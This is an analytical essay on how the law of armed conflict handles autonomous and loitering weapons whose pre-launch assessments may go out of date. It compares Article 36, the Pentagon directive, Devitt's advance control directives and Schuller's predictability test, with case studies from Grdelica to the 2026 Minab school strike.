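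A chosen target can also stop being identifiable. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The commander chose the formation as the target, but the drones would have to identify which tanks were still part of it. Defenders of existing law could say that any sensible commander expects tanks to scatter, so the original decision can allow for it. That is reasonable if the only tanks nearby are the enemy's.

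The objection based on existing weapons therefore succeeds against a demand for perfect awareness or for a way to abort every strike. It is much weaker against Article 36, which asks only for "adequate" information, a wording that Horowitz and Scharre also prefer.

### What the Pentagon requires

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, requires enough testing and training to give confidence that a weapon will complete engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area" that is "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If the weapon cannot do this, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". The 2012 version mentioned the timeframe but not the area.

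Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, who wrote the 2015 paper on existing weapons, also worked on this policy. Scharre led the group that drafted the original directive, as he recalls in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), and Horowitz later oversaw the revision as a Pentagon official. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must do so again before the armed forces receive them. The policy does not require a "human in the loop", a phrase that never appeared in it, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. A modified weapon needs a new review if its intended surroundings differ substantially from those the officials approved.

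The directive keeps a weapon within the limits its commander intended, but it sets no standard for how tight those limits should be. It allows a commander to order a six-hour search over 25 km², as long as the weapon stops at 16:00 and stays inside the boundary. It would also allow a general to order a month-long search, although it separately requires commanders to follow the law of war. The directive does not cover mines and, according to Human Rights Watch (2023), does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones.

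President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. It ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 wording is probably still in force.

The memorandum's main purpose is to speed up the military use of AI, but one of its definitions is relevant to the dispute about calling off attacks. It requires the AI that national security agencies adopt to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and take corrective action as needed. Applied strictly to a loitering weapon, this would favour keeping a communications link with it. However, the words "as needed" allow much discretion, and the definition is a matter of American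 policy, not an interpretation of Article 57.

### How far this is from Article 36's demand

The two sides would often permit and forbid the same operations. Both want a human to make an informed decision before launch and think a commander must consider what may change. Boothby's condition that the planners' conclusions stay valid throughout the search is close to Article 36's demand that the commander's information still be relevant when the weapon strikes. Existing law also gives some weight to limits in time and space. Hua notes that when the International Court of Justice considered nuclear weapons in 1996, it doubted that they could comply with the law because nobody can contain their destructive force "in either space or time". The Court was considering blast and radiation, though, not a small warhead whose point of impact is unknown.

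The two views differ most clearly over a target that arrives after launch, such as the column of tanks at 15:00. Article 36 would require a new human decision. Defenders of existing law see no need for one if the commander reasonably foresaw such a column and judged that strikes on it would be lawful.

They also disagree about who should set the limits, and when. A reasonableness test lets each commander set them, and a court may examine the result years later, if at all. Article 36 wants governments to agree on an obligation that applies before anyone launches the weapon. Its concern about gradual change has some merit, because judges compare a commander with other reasonable commanders. If armed forces come to regard six-hour searches as normal, a six-hour search will look more reasonable. Article 36's own standard of "adequate" information could also be interpreted more loosely over time,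 but a duty to set limits for each attack would at least make that change easier to see.

### Applying the standard to the field

On this view, the decision in the half-hour version of the example is fairly clearly valid, since the commander has just assessed the field and has good reason to expect no civilians. If a family unexpectedly drives in at 10:20 and dies beside a tank, the commander has not broken the law by failing to predict it. The commander would still have to consider the target profile and the number of strikes, as Article 36 and the Red Cross also require. Since tank crews sometimes surrender, the commander should also keep a link to the weapon if feasible, although someone who thinks Article 57 binds only those able to intervene would not insist on it.

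Whether the six-hour version is lawful depends on what is in the 25 km². On a closed desert range with reliable intelligence, the operation could be lawful without any new decision, and the strike at 15:50 on a tank that arrived at 15:00 would be covered by the judgement made at 10:00. On farmland with villages and open roads, a reasonable commander would foresee civilians near the tanks at some point in the afternoon. The commander should not launch unless the military advantage is great enough to justify the expected harm and no feasible precaution could reduce that harm. Because the standard excludes hindsight, a decision to launch without meeting these conditions would have been wrong at 10:00 even if nobody drove in and the weapon hit only tanks.

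## The view that conditions can be set in advance

On this view, a commander can decide on a strike in advance by setting the conditions for it, just as an investor who tells a broker to sell a share if its price falls below £50 has decided on that sale, even if it goes through while the investor is asleep. At 10:00, for example, a commander could order a weapon to strike an armoured vehicle only if no other kind of vehicle and nobody on foot is within 200 metres of it. The commander then doesn't have to predict that no civilians will come near. A strike at 15:50 that meets the condition carries out the 10:00 decision, even though the commander knew nothing about that particular vehicle.

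Unlike a reasonable prediction, a condition can make the weapon hold fire if a family drives up. To follow such a condition, the weapon in the example would also need a way to detect people and ordinary vehicles, because its sensor currently responds only to armoured vehicles.

### Advance control directives

Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, develops the idea in *Meaningful Human Command*. She is concerned with operations in which people cannot make good decisions while the machine is running. A swarm may have too many members to follow, a cyber defence may react too fast, and an undersea patrol may be so slow that its supervisors stop paying attention. She proposes that people do the thinking beforehand and record it in an "advance control directive". The process would work roughly like this:

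1. The commander works with lawyers, engineers, operational experts and specialists in simulation and decision-making. They model the battlefield on a computer and run the mission under many conditions, slowing down fast operations and speeding up slow ones until people can follow each decision.
2. From the results, the team sets the actions the machine may take and the conditions that trigger them.
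3. The commander signs the directive before the mission. This requires detailed knowledge of the weapon, while more senior officers need to understand the main decision points.
4. During the mission, the weapon compares its sensor data with the scenarios in the directive and acts within the limits set there. It keeps a record, which the commander receives when contact resumes.

The directive would describe the weapon, the terrain and weather it can operate in, and the missions it may carry out. It would also set out the legal obligations, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and how responsibility for the weapon's functions is divided between the manufacturer and the commander. Finally, it would cover safety procedures, the recovery of damaged machines, and the records needed for a later review.

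Since so many people contribute, Devitt considers whether the team should share responsibility. She mentions Australian proposals to make the software company liable for accidents while a car is driving itself, but thinks war is different, because acts of war are political and their legitimacy depends on tying them to particular people. She claims that if the use of an autonomous weapon is justified in a particular case, a directive should explain why and let others examine the reasons. She does not endorse any specific weapon.

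Amoroso and Tamburrini object to a Dutch approach that likewise places human control at the planning stage. They find it largely unhelpful for targets of opportunity, which appear during an operation, and deeply problematic where civilians are present. The first objection also applies to a directive, even though it is more detailed than an ordinary plan, because the tank that arrives at 15:00 is still a target of opportunity.

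### Where the comparison with medicine holds

Devitt's model is the advance care directive, which came into use in the 1970s so that people near the end of life could refuse treatments such as tube feeding. A patient decides while able to think clearly, and doctors follow that decision after the patient loses this ability. The comparison shows that a decision can keep its authority long after it is made, even when lives depend on it.

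The comparison with medical directives also helps explain what makes a signature meaningful. A patient who received misleading information has not really consented, and a directive carries more weight after long discussions with doctors than after one conversation. Devitt applies this to commanders, arguing that an officer who signs after seeing only the facts that suit somebody else's agenda has not decided freely and cannot bear full moral responsibility for the decision.

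The comparison with a patient's directive fails because the commander puts other people's lives at risk. Devitt acknowledges that commanders do not risk their own bodies by signing, but replies that they risk legal liability and psychological harm. Those risks may make commanders careful, but a patient's directive has authority because it concerns the patient's own body, and the family on the track has not agreed to anything. A commander's authority to endanger them has to come from the law of armed conflict, and signing cannot add to that authority.

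If the directive does not fit what has happened, a doctor or relative at the bedside can ask what the patient would have wanted. Devitt counts it as an advantage that a machine cannot change its mind or depart from its authorised actions. This helps in situations the team planned for, but it is a serious weakness in any others.

Medical directives have a disappointing record, even though people are there to interpret them. They have helped some patients with dementia and some elderly patients in New York during the COVID-19 pandemic, but Devitt reports extensive evidence that they fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Illness changes quickly, and patients and doctors struggle to discuss the possibilities in enough depth. In war, an enemy is also trying to upset the plan. Devitt writes that a detailed, phased plan nearly led British forces to disaster at Goose Green in the Falklands War.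 She hopes that directives will work better for machines with a narrow set of functions, which is plausible for a torpedo sent to disable one ship.

### Constant care and newer information

A directive is based on what people thought before launch. Hua, who opposes a blanket requirement of human approval, would let a weapon capable of learning respond to changes since then.

The argument concerns the duty in Article 57 to take constant care to spare civilians. Hua treats this as the core duty from which the more specific precautions follow, but the law does not define it. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia called the obligation to do everything feasible "high but not absolute". The Tallinn Manual, in which experts restate the law for cyber operations, says commanders must remain sensitive to the effects of their activities throughout an operation. Neither source says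 how much control a human must have over a weapon.

The legal scholar David Akerson argues that autonomy breaches the duty of care because it separates the force that owes the care from its ability to exercise it. Hua replies that the duty exists to spare civilians, so the test is whether human involvement helps to do that. Each stage of military targeting adds a delay, so a commander's approval might rest on information from 10:00 when the weapon acts at 15:50. A learning weapon could update its information continuously and act on what it had at 15:50.

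In Hua's main example, a future weapon chooses target X, and striking it would cause ten civilian casualties. A supervisor overrides the weapon and picks target Y, which looks more lawful because it resembles a familiar case. Hua writes that striking Y would cause fewer than ten casualties, but the argument makes sense only if it would cause more. Hua concludes that the duty of constant care would then require keeping the human out of the decision.

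The example assumes what it needs to prove, which is that the weapon is right. Hua tells readers so, but the supervisor sees only a strange choice by a machine, which could be an insight or a malfunction. Hua recognises part of this problem, accepting that people may trust machines too much but may also overrule a correct choice because it looks odd, and so wants designers to test each weapon with many different operators. Such tests could show whether overrides save lives on average, but a supervisor could not tell from them whether a particular choice was an insight or a malfunction.

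Human approval has also failed in some cases. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* compares the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 with the shooting down of two American helicopters over Iraq in 1994, where investigators found 130 human errors. The embassy strike should have involved little uncertainty, since the intended target was known and could not move. The helicopters were moving and unidentified, and according to the article, autonomous weapons cannot yet handle engagements of that kind. The tanks in the example are more like the helicopters, because they move and nobody has selected them individually.

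*Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) disputes the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller's claim, which is close to Hua's, that machines could follow the law better because they do not depend on human abilities. It objects that comparing people with machines is wrong because armed forces mostly combine the two. Article 36's *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, a statement from March 2026, says that systems which recommend targets have so far led to more attacks with little human evaluation. It argues that imagined benefits should not outweigh the harm civilians have actually suffered. This is a fair warning about how armies may use the technology, but it does not show that Hua's future weapon is impossible.

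### Dynamic diligence and reasonable predictability

Peter Margulies's standard of "dynamic diligence", as Hua describes it, falls between a fixed directive and Hua's position. The weapon must be able to request human review in riskier settings, such as a town with civilians, and people must be able to override it at any time, but they do not have to approve every strike. Approval may not be feasible when a weapon has to react very fast, and Margulies thinks the law would not require people to intervene if the weapon could do the job at least as well. He considers it an empirical question whether human input protects civilians or puts them at greater risk.

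Hua adopts the test of "reasonable predictability" from Alan Schuller, a US Marine Corps lawyer. The test requires people to be able to predict reasonably well, before launch, that the weapon will comply with the law. Only behaviour relevant to the law has to be predictable, so the route the weapon takes to a target may not matter.

Schuller adds in *Artificial Intelligence Effecting Human Decisions to Kill* (2019) that engineers have to express a machine's goals as quantities. They can do this with "do not kill more than five civilians", provided the machine can recognise civilians, but not with "do the right thing". His example of a favourable case is an unmanned submarine that hunts enemy submarines. Software calculates a percentage of certainty from intercepted signals, sounds and movements, and the weapon attacks only if that percentage is above a threshold that people have set. Fixed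 rules can stop the attack, for example if the target is in a harbour or close to an unidentified vessel. There are few civilians at that depth, so the software has little potential civilian harm to take into account.

Schuller's unfavourable case is an imaginary laser-armed robot that learns how to make enemy soldiers surrender. Its programmers must assume that it may take any action they have not forbidden, even one that no human would take. They could restrict it to killing instantly or waiting, but Schuller thinks this would waste much of the advantage of a learning system. Tightening the conditions set for any weapon makes it easier to predict but less able to adapt.

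### A school bus at 10:20

Suppose that in the half-hour version of the example, a small school bus carrying eight children turns into the field at 10:20 and stops 150 metres from a tank.

The 200-metre condition covers this case even if nobody thought of school buses when writing it. An order to strike *unless* an ambulance or a school bus is nearby would be much weaker, because it protects only the things that somebody listed and the sensor recognises. The commander could also order the weapon to strike *only if* nothing has entered the field since 10:00. This makes the original assessment the condition, but a cyclist or a cow entering the field could then end the mission.

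A fixed distance works less well when someone has to weigh military gain against civilian harm. If the tank is about to fire on a crowded village, a commander might lawfully accept some risk to the bus. If the tank is broken down and the warhead is large, even 250 metres may be too close. The commander could add a rule for each situation, but each rule would fix in advance how many civilian lives a certain kind of advantage is worth. A limit of five deaths is easy to program, but whether five deaths would be excessive depends on what destroying this tank would achieve at 10:20.

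Some changes would not be on anyone's list. Suppose shelling starts nearby, the crew of an armoured personnel carrier take the children inside for safety, and the empty bus drives away. By 10:25 the carrier matches the target profile and there is nothing else within 200 metres. A strike would meet the 200-metre condition but kill the eight children in the carrier. The order about anything entering the field would have prevented this only if the weapon had detected the bus.

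Margulies's standard handles both the weighing and the surprise fairly well if everything works. The weapon detects the bus and alerts an operator, who can weigh the danger from the tank against the danger to the children, or see the children climb into the carrier and stop the attack. But a weapon that cannot detect a bus will never send the alert, and the operator would have to notice the bus without help.

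Schuller's standard applies mainly to what people do before 10:00. If a road to a school crosses the field, people can predict that a bus may come and that a weapon with only a tank sensor will ignore it, so they should not launch. If the field is remote and the weapon reliably holds fire near other vehicles, the launch may well meet the standard. The children in the carrier would then die in an attack that met it, because reasonable predictability allows for some surprises. In this respect, Schuller's test resembles the view that a decision is valid if it was reasonable when made, but it gives more weight to how the weapon behaves.

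### Checking whether the conditions still hold

All these proposals except a pure prediction require the weapon, or someone watching it, to detect a change. Software can check a time, a position or a distance quite easily, but checking whether the surroundings still resemble those its designers expected is much harder.

Devitt gives the example of a ground robot that reports 95% confidence that the object ahead is an enemy truck. That figure measures how well the sensor data fit the software's model, and it is reliable only if conditions resemble those in the training data. In fog, the software might mistake every vehicle for a truck, and an enemy could produce the same 95% with cardboard cut-outs of wheels. The weapon therefore also needs a way to check whether its confidence figure is reliable. Devitt notes that researchers have compared this to a possibly unsolvable problem in cognitive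 science, working out which of countless facts are relevant.

Combining several kinds of sensor can reduce errors. If a camera and a radar each miss 5% of buses, and their errors are independent, they will both miss only 0.25% of buses. But the errors may not be independent. A hedge can hide a bus from both sensors, and Devitt warns that an enemy may plant false evidence for several sensors at once.

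False alarms can also end missions unnecessarily. Suppose the weapon checks for civilians once a minute, with an invented false-alarm rate of 5% per check. In an empty field, the chance of at least one false alarm in half an hour is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%, so most missions would end early. If engineers cut the rate to 0.1%, the chance falls to 3% over half an hour but is still 30% over six hours. They can often reduce false alarms by making the check less sensitive, but it then misses more civilians. Longer missions increase the pressure to lower the sensitivity.

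Even so, a good check could make a large difference. At the invented rate used earlier, the chance of at least one event such as a family driving up was about 78% in the six-hour version. If the weapon detects 95% of these events and holds fire, the chance that it misses at least one falls to about 7%. That is still about 14 times the 0.5% risk in the half-hour version without a check. The 7% figure also assumes that the sensor works as well at dusk or in rain as it did in testing.

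### Is computation a legal judgement?

The group Article 36 would object even if a machine could check the preset conditions perfectly, because it wants a human to judge each attack. In his 2016 paper for the group, Richard Moyes describes programming that judgement into a machine as an abrogation of human legal agency.

His 2019 paper for Article 36 also raises practical objections to weapons that hold fire when they detect something protected, such as an ambulance. Many kinds of vehicle serve as ambulances, and their markings are not always visible. The commander has to understand two sets of sensor conditions and how they interact. Civilians who do not match the protected profile lose the legal presumption that people and objects are civilian, and the burden shifts to them to be recognisable. Armies may also feel free to attack in places they know little about, because they expect the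 weapon to identify what is protected.

Better engineering could answer the first two of these objections, and an "only if" condition partly answers the third, since it treats everything unidentified as a reason to hold fire. The argument in the 2016 paper is about who must decide, and on that point the two sides are closer than they seem. Schuller also says that judging whether force is lawful is a human task, and Devitt wants a named commander to sign. The two sides disagree about whether a person's judgement of a type of situation counts as a judgement of each case.

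The answer depends on whether the condition stops a strike or allows one. A weapon that holds fire because something is within 200 metres only has to measure a distance, and nobody needs to make a legal judgement. Moyes himself accepts that it might be manageable for a ship's missile defence to stop firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire, as long as the crew do not use this as a reason to supervise it less. His objection is much stronger against a condition that allows a strike despite the children nearby, because someone must then decide that their deaths would not be excessive, and at 10:00 nobody knew they would be there.

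Moyes suggests a rule that commanders judging whether an attack is lawful could not assume that the weapon will detect and avoid civilians. This would stop them from relying on such checks to justify larger operations. In the six-hour version, the commander would have to use the 78% figure and treat the reduction to 7% as an extra safeguard. Defenders of advance conditions can object that the proportionality rule concerns the harm the commander actually expects, which ignoring a well-tested check would overstate. They have a good point about the existing rule, but their case requires test results from conditions like those in the field, including those that arise after launch.

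## What makes an assessment go out of date

The four views treat a change on the battlefield differently, but all depend on some idea of how likely a change is. Richard Moyes of Article 36 suggests that time and area are only a proxy for how well the user understands the surroundings. If he is right, six hours could be acceptable for a commander who understands the surroundings well enough, and even thirty minutes would be too long for one who does not.

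### What the weapon will do and what it will meet

*The Black Box, Unlocked* is a 2020 study of military AI by Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, which published it. According to the study's press release, *Mystery Machines* (2020), it was still quite unclear what "predictable" means for an intelligent system. Holland Michel distinguishes technical predictability, meaning whether a system performs as well in use as it did in testing, from operational predictability, meaning whether people can anticipate its individual actions. One of his examples is a drone that maps the inside of a building. Engineers may have tested it so well that it almost never fails, but its operator still can't predict which way it will turn, because nobody knows the layout until the drone has flown through.

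Technical predictability is roughly what the predictability of the weapon means here. Operational predictability also depends on the predictability of the environment.

The environment can also make the weapon itself less predictable. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that weapons using modern AI may misclassify targets in unfamiliar conditions. Devitt's robot in fog is an example. A mine is very predictable because its spring responds to weight in the same way in any weather, although people often leave mines in very unpredictable environments.

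A commander gets more warning of new arrivals on the open sea than in a town, and there are fewer people there. A merchant ship at 15 knots covers about 170 km in six hours. A navy that has tracked every ship within that distance of an area therefore knows at 10:00 which of them could reach it by 16:00, although it would have to watch a wider area for fast boats and aircraft. A car at 60 km/h covers 30 km in half an hour, so even if an assessment only had to last that long, the commander would need to know about every car within 30 km to be equally sure. In a town, the commander also doesn't know who is inside every building, and a child can get from a doorway to the street in seconds.

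### A model with invented rates

The earlier model of random events also shows how time, area and environment combine. If changes that would have altered the commander's decision happen at an average rate of λ per square kilometre per hour, the chance of no such change in area A over time t is e^(−λAt).

The rates in the table and the 95% threshold in the last column are invented, since the law sets no such figure. The rate for farmland is twice the one used earlier for an ordinary field because it covers every change that would have altered the decision, including a tank no longer being worth destroying. The earlier rate covered only unforeseen events that would make a strike unlawful.

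| Setting | Changes per km² per hour (λ) | Chance of no change, 1 km² for half an hour | Chance of no change, 25 km² for six hours | Largest area × time for a 95% chance of no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 2 | 37% | Practically zero | 0.026 km²-hours |
| Farmland | 0.02 | 99% | 5% | 2.6 km²-hours |
| Open sea | 0.0005 | Over 99.9% | 93% | 103 km²-hours |

On farmland, the commander could stay above 95% by letting the weapon search 1 km² for about two and a half hours, or 25 km² for about six minutes. In the town, it could search 1 km² for only a minute and a half. At sea, it could search 25 km² for just over four hours, so the six-hour version falls just below 95% even there.

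In this model, time and area matter only through the expected number of changes, λAt, so a rate 40 times lower allows an envelope 40 times larger. Moyes's word "proxy" describes their role well.

Even so, the model supports limiting time and area, because a commander can set both exactly but can only estimate λ, and the estimate may be badly wrong. If the true rate is ten times the estimate, the chance of no change falls from 99% to about 90% in the half-hour version on farmland, and from 93% to 47% in the six-hour version at sea. Tight limits therefore protect people against a commander's mistakes about the environment, including thinking that a place is emptier than it is.

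### What the model leaves out

Changes cluster, because children leave school together and refugees often travel in groups. If changes on the farmland come in groups of five, with the same average number per hour, the groups arrive at a fifth of the rate, and the chance that the six-hour version meets none rises from 5% to 55%. But when a group does arrive, many more people are in danger at once. Changes also come at particular times of day, so a two-hour search at night could easily be safer than a ten-minute search next to a school when lessons end.

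A ceasefire or the surrender of a whole force makes the assessment void everywhere at once. A shorter search reduces the chance of this happening before the search ends, but a smaller area does not. If the chance of a ceasefire is about 1% per hour, another invented figure, it is about 0.5% over half an hour and 6% over six hours, whether the weapon covers 1 km² or 25 km². This weakens the idea, which fits the Red Cross and SIPRI account, that a commander can make up for a longer time with a smaller area. A weapon that searches 1 km² for 150 hours has the same area multiplied by time as one that searches 25 km² for six hours, but the chance of a ceasefire during the search is 78% instead of 6%. Commanders can plan for some of these changes, since a truce often has an announced starting time and they can set the weapon to stop before it.

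Time in the model should be measured from when someone last looked at the area, which may be well before launch. If the commander launches the half-hour version on farmland at 10:00 using a photograph taken at 07:00, that time is three and a half hours, and the chance of no change falls from 99% to 93%.

Another assumption of the model is that the assessment was right at the start. If the commander's assessment had only a 90% chance of being right at 10:00, no time limit can raise that chance above 90% at 10:30.

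Finally, the enemy may respond to the weapon. A tank crew that hears a drone may park beside a house, so the weapon's presence itself makes a change more likely. A rate of change that the commander measured on a quiet day would not account for this.

### The train at Grdelica

On 12 April 1999, during the bombing of Yugoslavia, a NATO aircraft launched a guided bomb from many miles away at a railway bridge in the Grdelica gorge in Serbia. A passenger train came onto the bridge just before the bomb hit. The crew then aimed a second bomb at the other end of the bridge, and it hit the train too. At least ten people died.

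A committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal reviewed the attack. NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, had said that the man guiding the first bomb saw the train less than a second before impact, too late to steer the bomb away. NATO had published its video of the attack at several times real speed, which made the train seem to appear more suddenly than it did. The committee therefore considered a critic's more generous estimate of the reaction time, but even that probably gave the man less than seven or eight seconds. The committee accepted that the bridge was a military objective and that NATO had not deliberately targeted the train. Its members disagreed about whether the crew had been reckless with the second bomb, but they all advised against a criminal investigation.

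The two parts of the crew's assessment went out of date at very different speeds. The bridge had been a military objective for some time and remained one throughout the attack, but the belief that nobody was on it became false within seconds. No practical limit on duration would have prevented the first hit, because the limit would have had to be shorter than the time a single bomb took to reach the bridge.

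A model of random events also fits train arrivals poorly, because trains usually run to a timetable. War disrupts timetables, but a planner who knows that a line is carrying passengers can still expect a train at some point. Better information about the railway might therefore have helped, even though a shorter time could not have.

The second bomb shows a limit of relying on repeated human decisions. The crew had seen the train and made a new decision, as Article 36 would want before a new attack, but they hit the train again. According to Clark, smoke and cloud covered the bridge and the train had slid forward after the first explosion. A new decision helps only if the person making it can see what has changed. Still, an autonomous weapon authorized to strike twice might have attacked again without any new human decision.

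### Eight hours of watching in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone fired a Hellfire missile at a Toyota in a courtyard in Kabul. It killed ten civilians, seven of them children. American personnel had followed the car for about eight hours because they believed the driver was preparing to bomb the airport. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and what the personnel took for explosives was probably containers of water.

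The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike and blamed execution errors, confirmation bias and poor communication, but found no violation of the law of war. He found that the video showed a child in the area two minutes before launch, though he thought the child was easy to miss in real time. Relatives told reporters that children had run out to meet the car as it came home.

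As with the train at Grdelica, the children's arrival made the assessment of the courtyard out of date in the last few minutes, so a thirty-minute limit on the weapon would have made no difference. The belief about Ahmadi, however, had been false all day. The Americans had much more recent information than the commander in the six-hour version of the example would have by mid-afternoon, but they did not realize their mistake because they interpreted each stop the car made in light of what they already suspected.

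Supporters of limits on time and area can reasonably say that nobody proposed those limits as a way to correct false beliefs. In Article 36's podcast, Moyes says that acting on insufficient information is also a problem, but he is not sure that the group's rules on time and space would cover it, and he calls this an "interesting boundary issue". The rules would not cover Kabul, where the people who made the decision had plenty of time and a very small target area but were wrong about what was in it.

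### Patriot batteries in 2003

*Increasing complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, explains that some existing autonomous weapons have raised fewer legal and ethical concerns than newer ones because they stay in fixed positions, have users nearby and use simple target profiles. By these standards, an air-defence battery should be among the easiest weapons to control.

On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The classification criteria were very broad, covering many missiles from around the world rather than only those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had probably failed.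 The battery also lacked some of its communications equipment, so its crew had a poor picture of what else was in the sky.

The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire on the Tornado. Their training had emphasised reacting quickly and trusting the system, and they fired. The board thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. On 2 April a Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

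A longer gap between detection and the use of force would probably have saved the Tornado's two crew members. This is consistent with the position of Article 36, which wants to limit how long a weapon may operate, not how long people take to decide. Elizabeth Minor, a colleague of Moyes, says in the podcast that a weapon's speed is a slightly different aspect of time, and that users partly manage the risk by activating fast systems only briefly. But brief activation would not have helped this crew if the Tornado had flown past while the system was active.

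The environment made the broad target profile much more dangerous. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the main part of the war, while Iraq made nine ballistic missile attacks. If, as an illustration, the system had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 10,000, it would have made about four such mistakes, almost half the number of real missile attacks. A system with the same error rate would be much less likely to hit a friendly aircraft where few were flying. A weapon's predictability in tests is therefore a poor guide to how many of its alarms will be false in a given place.

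The Patriot shootdowns were only partly failures of weapons with tight limits, though they are often treated that way. The batteries were fixed and the engagement with the Tornado took about a minute, but air-defence crews had been on watch for much longer, and a person approved that launch. The failure was in a standing assessment that anything with the Tornado's flight profile was an enemy missile. With so many coalition aircraft in the sky, that assessment was unreliable from the start, rather than going out of date during the engagement.

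### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian harm, reports that at least 157 people were killed, including 123 children. According to Just Security, a preliminary US military inquiry concluded that American forces were probably responsible, but AP (2026) reports that President Trump said four months later that he did not think so.

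The building had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. According to Just Security, the Iranians fenced it off, painted it in bright colours and added playgrounds sometime between 2013 and 2016, but the US Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled it a military target. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the analyst recorded it in a tool that was not connected to the official target database, and the military later reviewed the building several times without updating that database. The satellite images the military used were reportedly seven years old.

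People had several chances to catch the mistake. Military reviewers would have looked over the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, but with old information they had little reason to doubt this target. *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a July report by Cohen for CNN, cites sources who say that senior commanders, in a hurry to provide targets at the start of the war, bypassed warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was severely out of date. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that these warnings were built into the software staff use to develop targets.

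The role of AI is less clear. The Decoder reports that a military system using Anthropic's Claude model suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Semafor's sources blame humans for the strike. But the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the Pentagon's internal investigation found excessive trust in AI as well as old intelligence and old satellite images. These accounts are compatible, since trusting AI too much is a human error.

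Amnesty International (2026) investigated the strike and, in a report published within three weeks, concluded that the United States had broken the law by failing to take all feasible precautions. If Cohen's sources are right about the ignored warnings, that conclusion is hard to dispute, because checking a recent satellite image of a fixed building is a highly feasible precaution. In that case, the rule against judging commanders in hindsight would also offer little protection, because the military had the relevant information even if the people choosing targets did not.

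Minab shows why a time limit should run from when someone last checked the target. The missiles' flight time was trivial compared with the years since the building had become a school, so limiting how long a weapon may operate would not have helped. Limiting the age of the information might have saved everyone in the building. Buildings rarely change use, which probably made old data seem acceptable, but even a low rate of change matters over several years and many targets. If one military building in 1,000 became civilian each year, seven-year-old images would be wrong about 0.7% of such buildings, or about seven in a list of 1,000. This rate is invented, and the images of other targets may have been newer, but a large target list can contain several schools even if each entry looks very reliable.

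Another part of the assessment, who was in the building, was changing by the minute. AP reported that teachers started calling parents to collect their children after news came that bombs had begun falling on Tehran at about 9:40. The first missile hit the school at about 11:15 or a little later, and many parents told reporters that they had had half an hour's notice or less. Had the missiles arrived an hour later, they would still have hit a school, but far fewer children might have been inside. An assessment of who is in a building does not always become more dangerous with time, because a delay can save lives by luck.

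### Landmines and almost unlimited duration

Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that at least 6,929 people were killed or injured in 2025, the highest annual total since 2020. At least 1,955 of them died, according to *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026), an article in the Norwegian engineering magazine Teknisk Ukeblad. The 2024 total was 6,279, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). Civilians made up 90% of the casualties that year, and children made up 46% of those whose age was known.

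These figures include people injured by shells and bombs that failed to explode on impact, and people who stepped on recently laid mines, so they do not measure the effect of long duration alone. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the rise largely to Myanmar, where a civil war continues, and to Syria. If a mine injures a farmer the day after a soldier lays it, the soldier could not control who walked there even over that short time.

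Syria provides the better evidence about duration. *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (Carey, 2026) links the rise in casualties to people going home after the war. Their return changed who was crossing the mined land, while the mines kept working as designed. A soldier who judged years ago that only enemy troops would cross a certain field may have been right at the time. That judgement no longer held once the fighting moved away, and the mine could not respond to the change.

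Multiplying area by time also gives misleading results for mines. If a mine has a pressure plate 10 cm across and stays armed for thirty years, the area in which something can trigger it, multiplied by the time, is only about 0.002 square-kilometre-hours. That is less than a two-hundredth of the figure for the half-hour version of the example, yet the mine is not the better controlled of the two. The main reason is that the end of a war, like a ceasefire, voids the assessment everywhere at once, however small the trigger area, and the war is very likely to end within thirty years. Treaty law already imposes time limits on some mines, which makes sense even when the trigger area is this small.

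Together, 10,000 mines have 10,000 times the trigger area of a single mine. Each trigger area is small, but if the army that laid the mines loses its maps, nobody knows which areas to keep people out of.

### Learning from strikes that humans aimed

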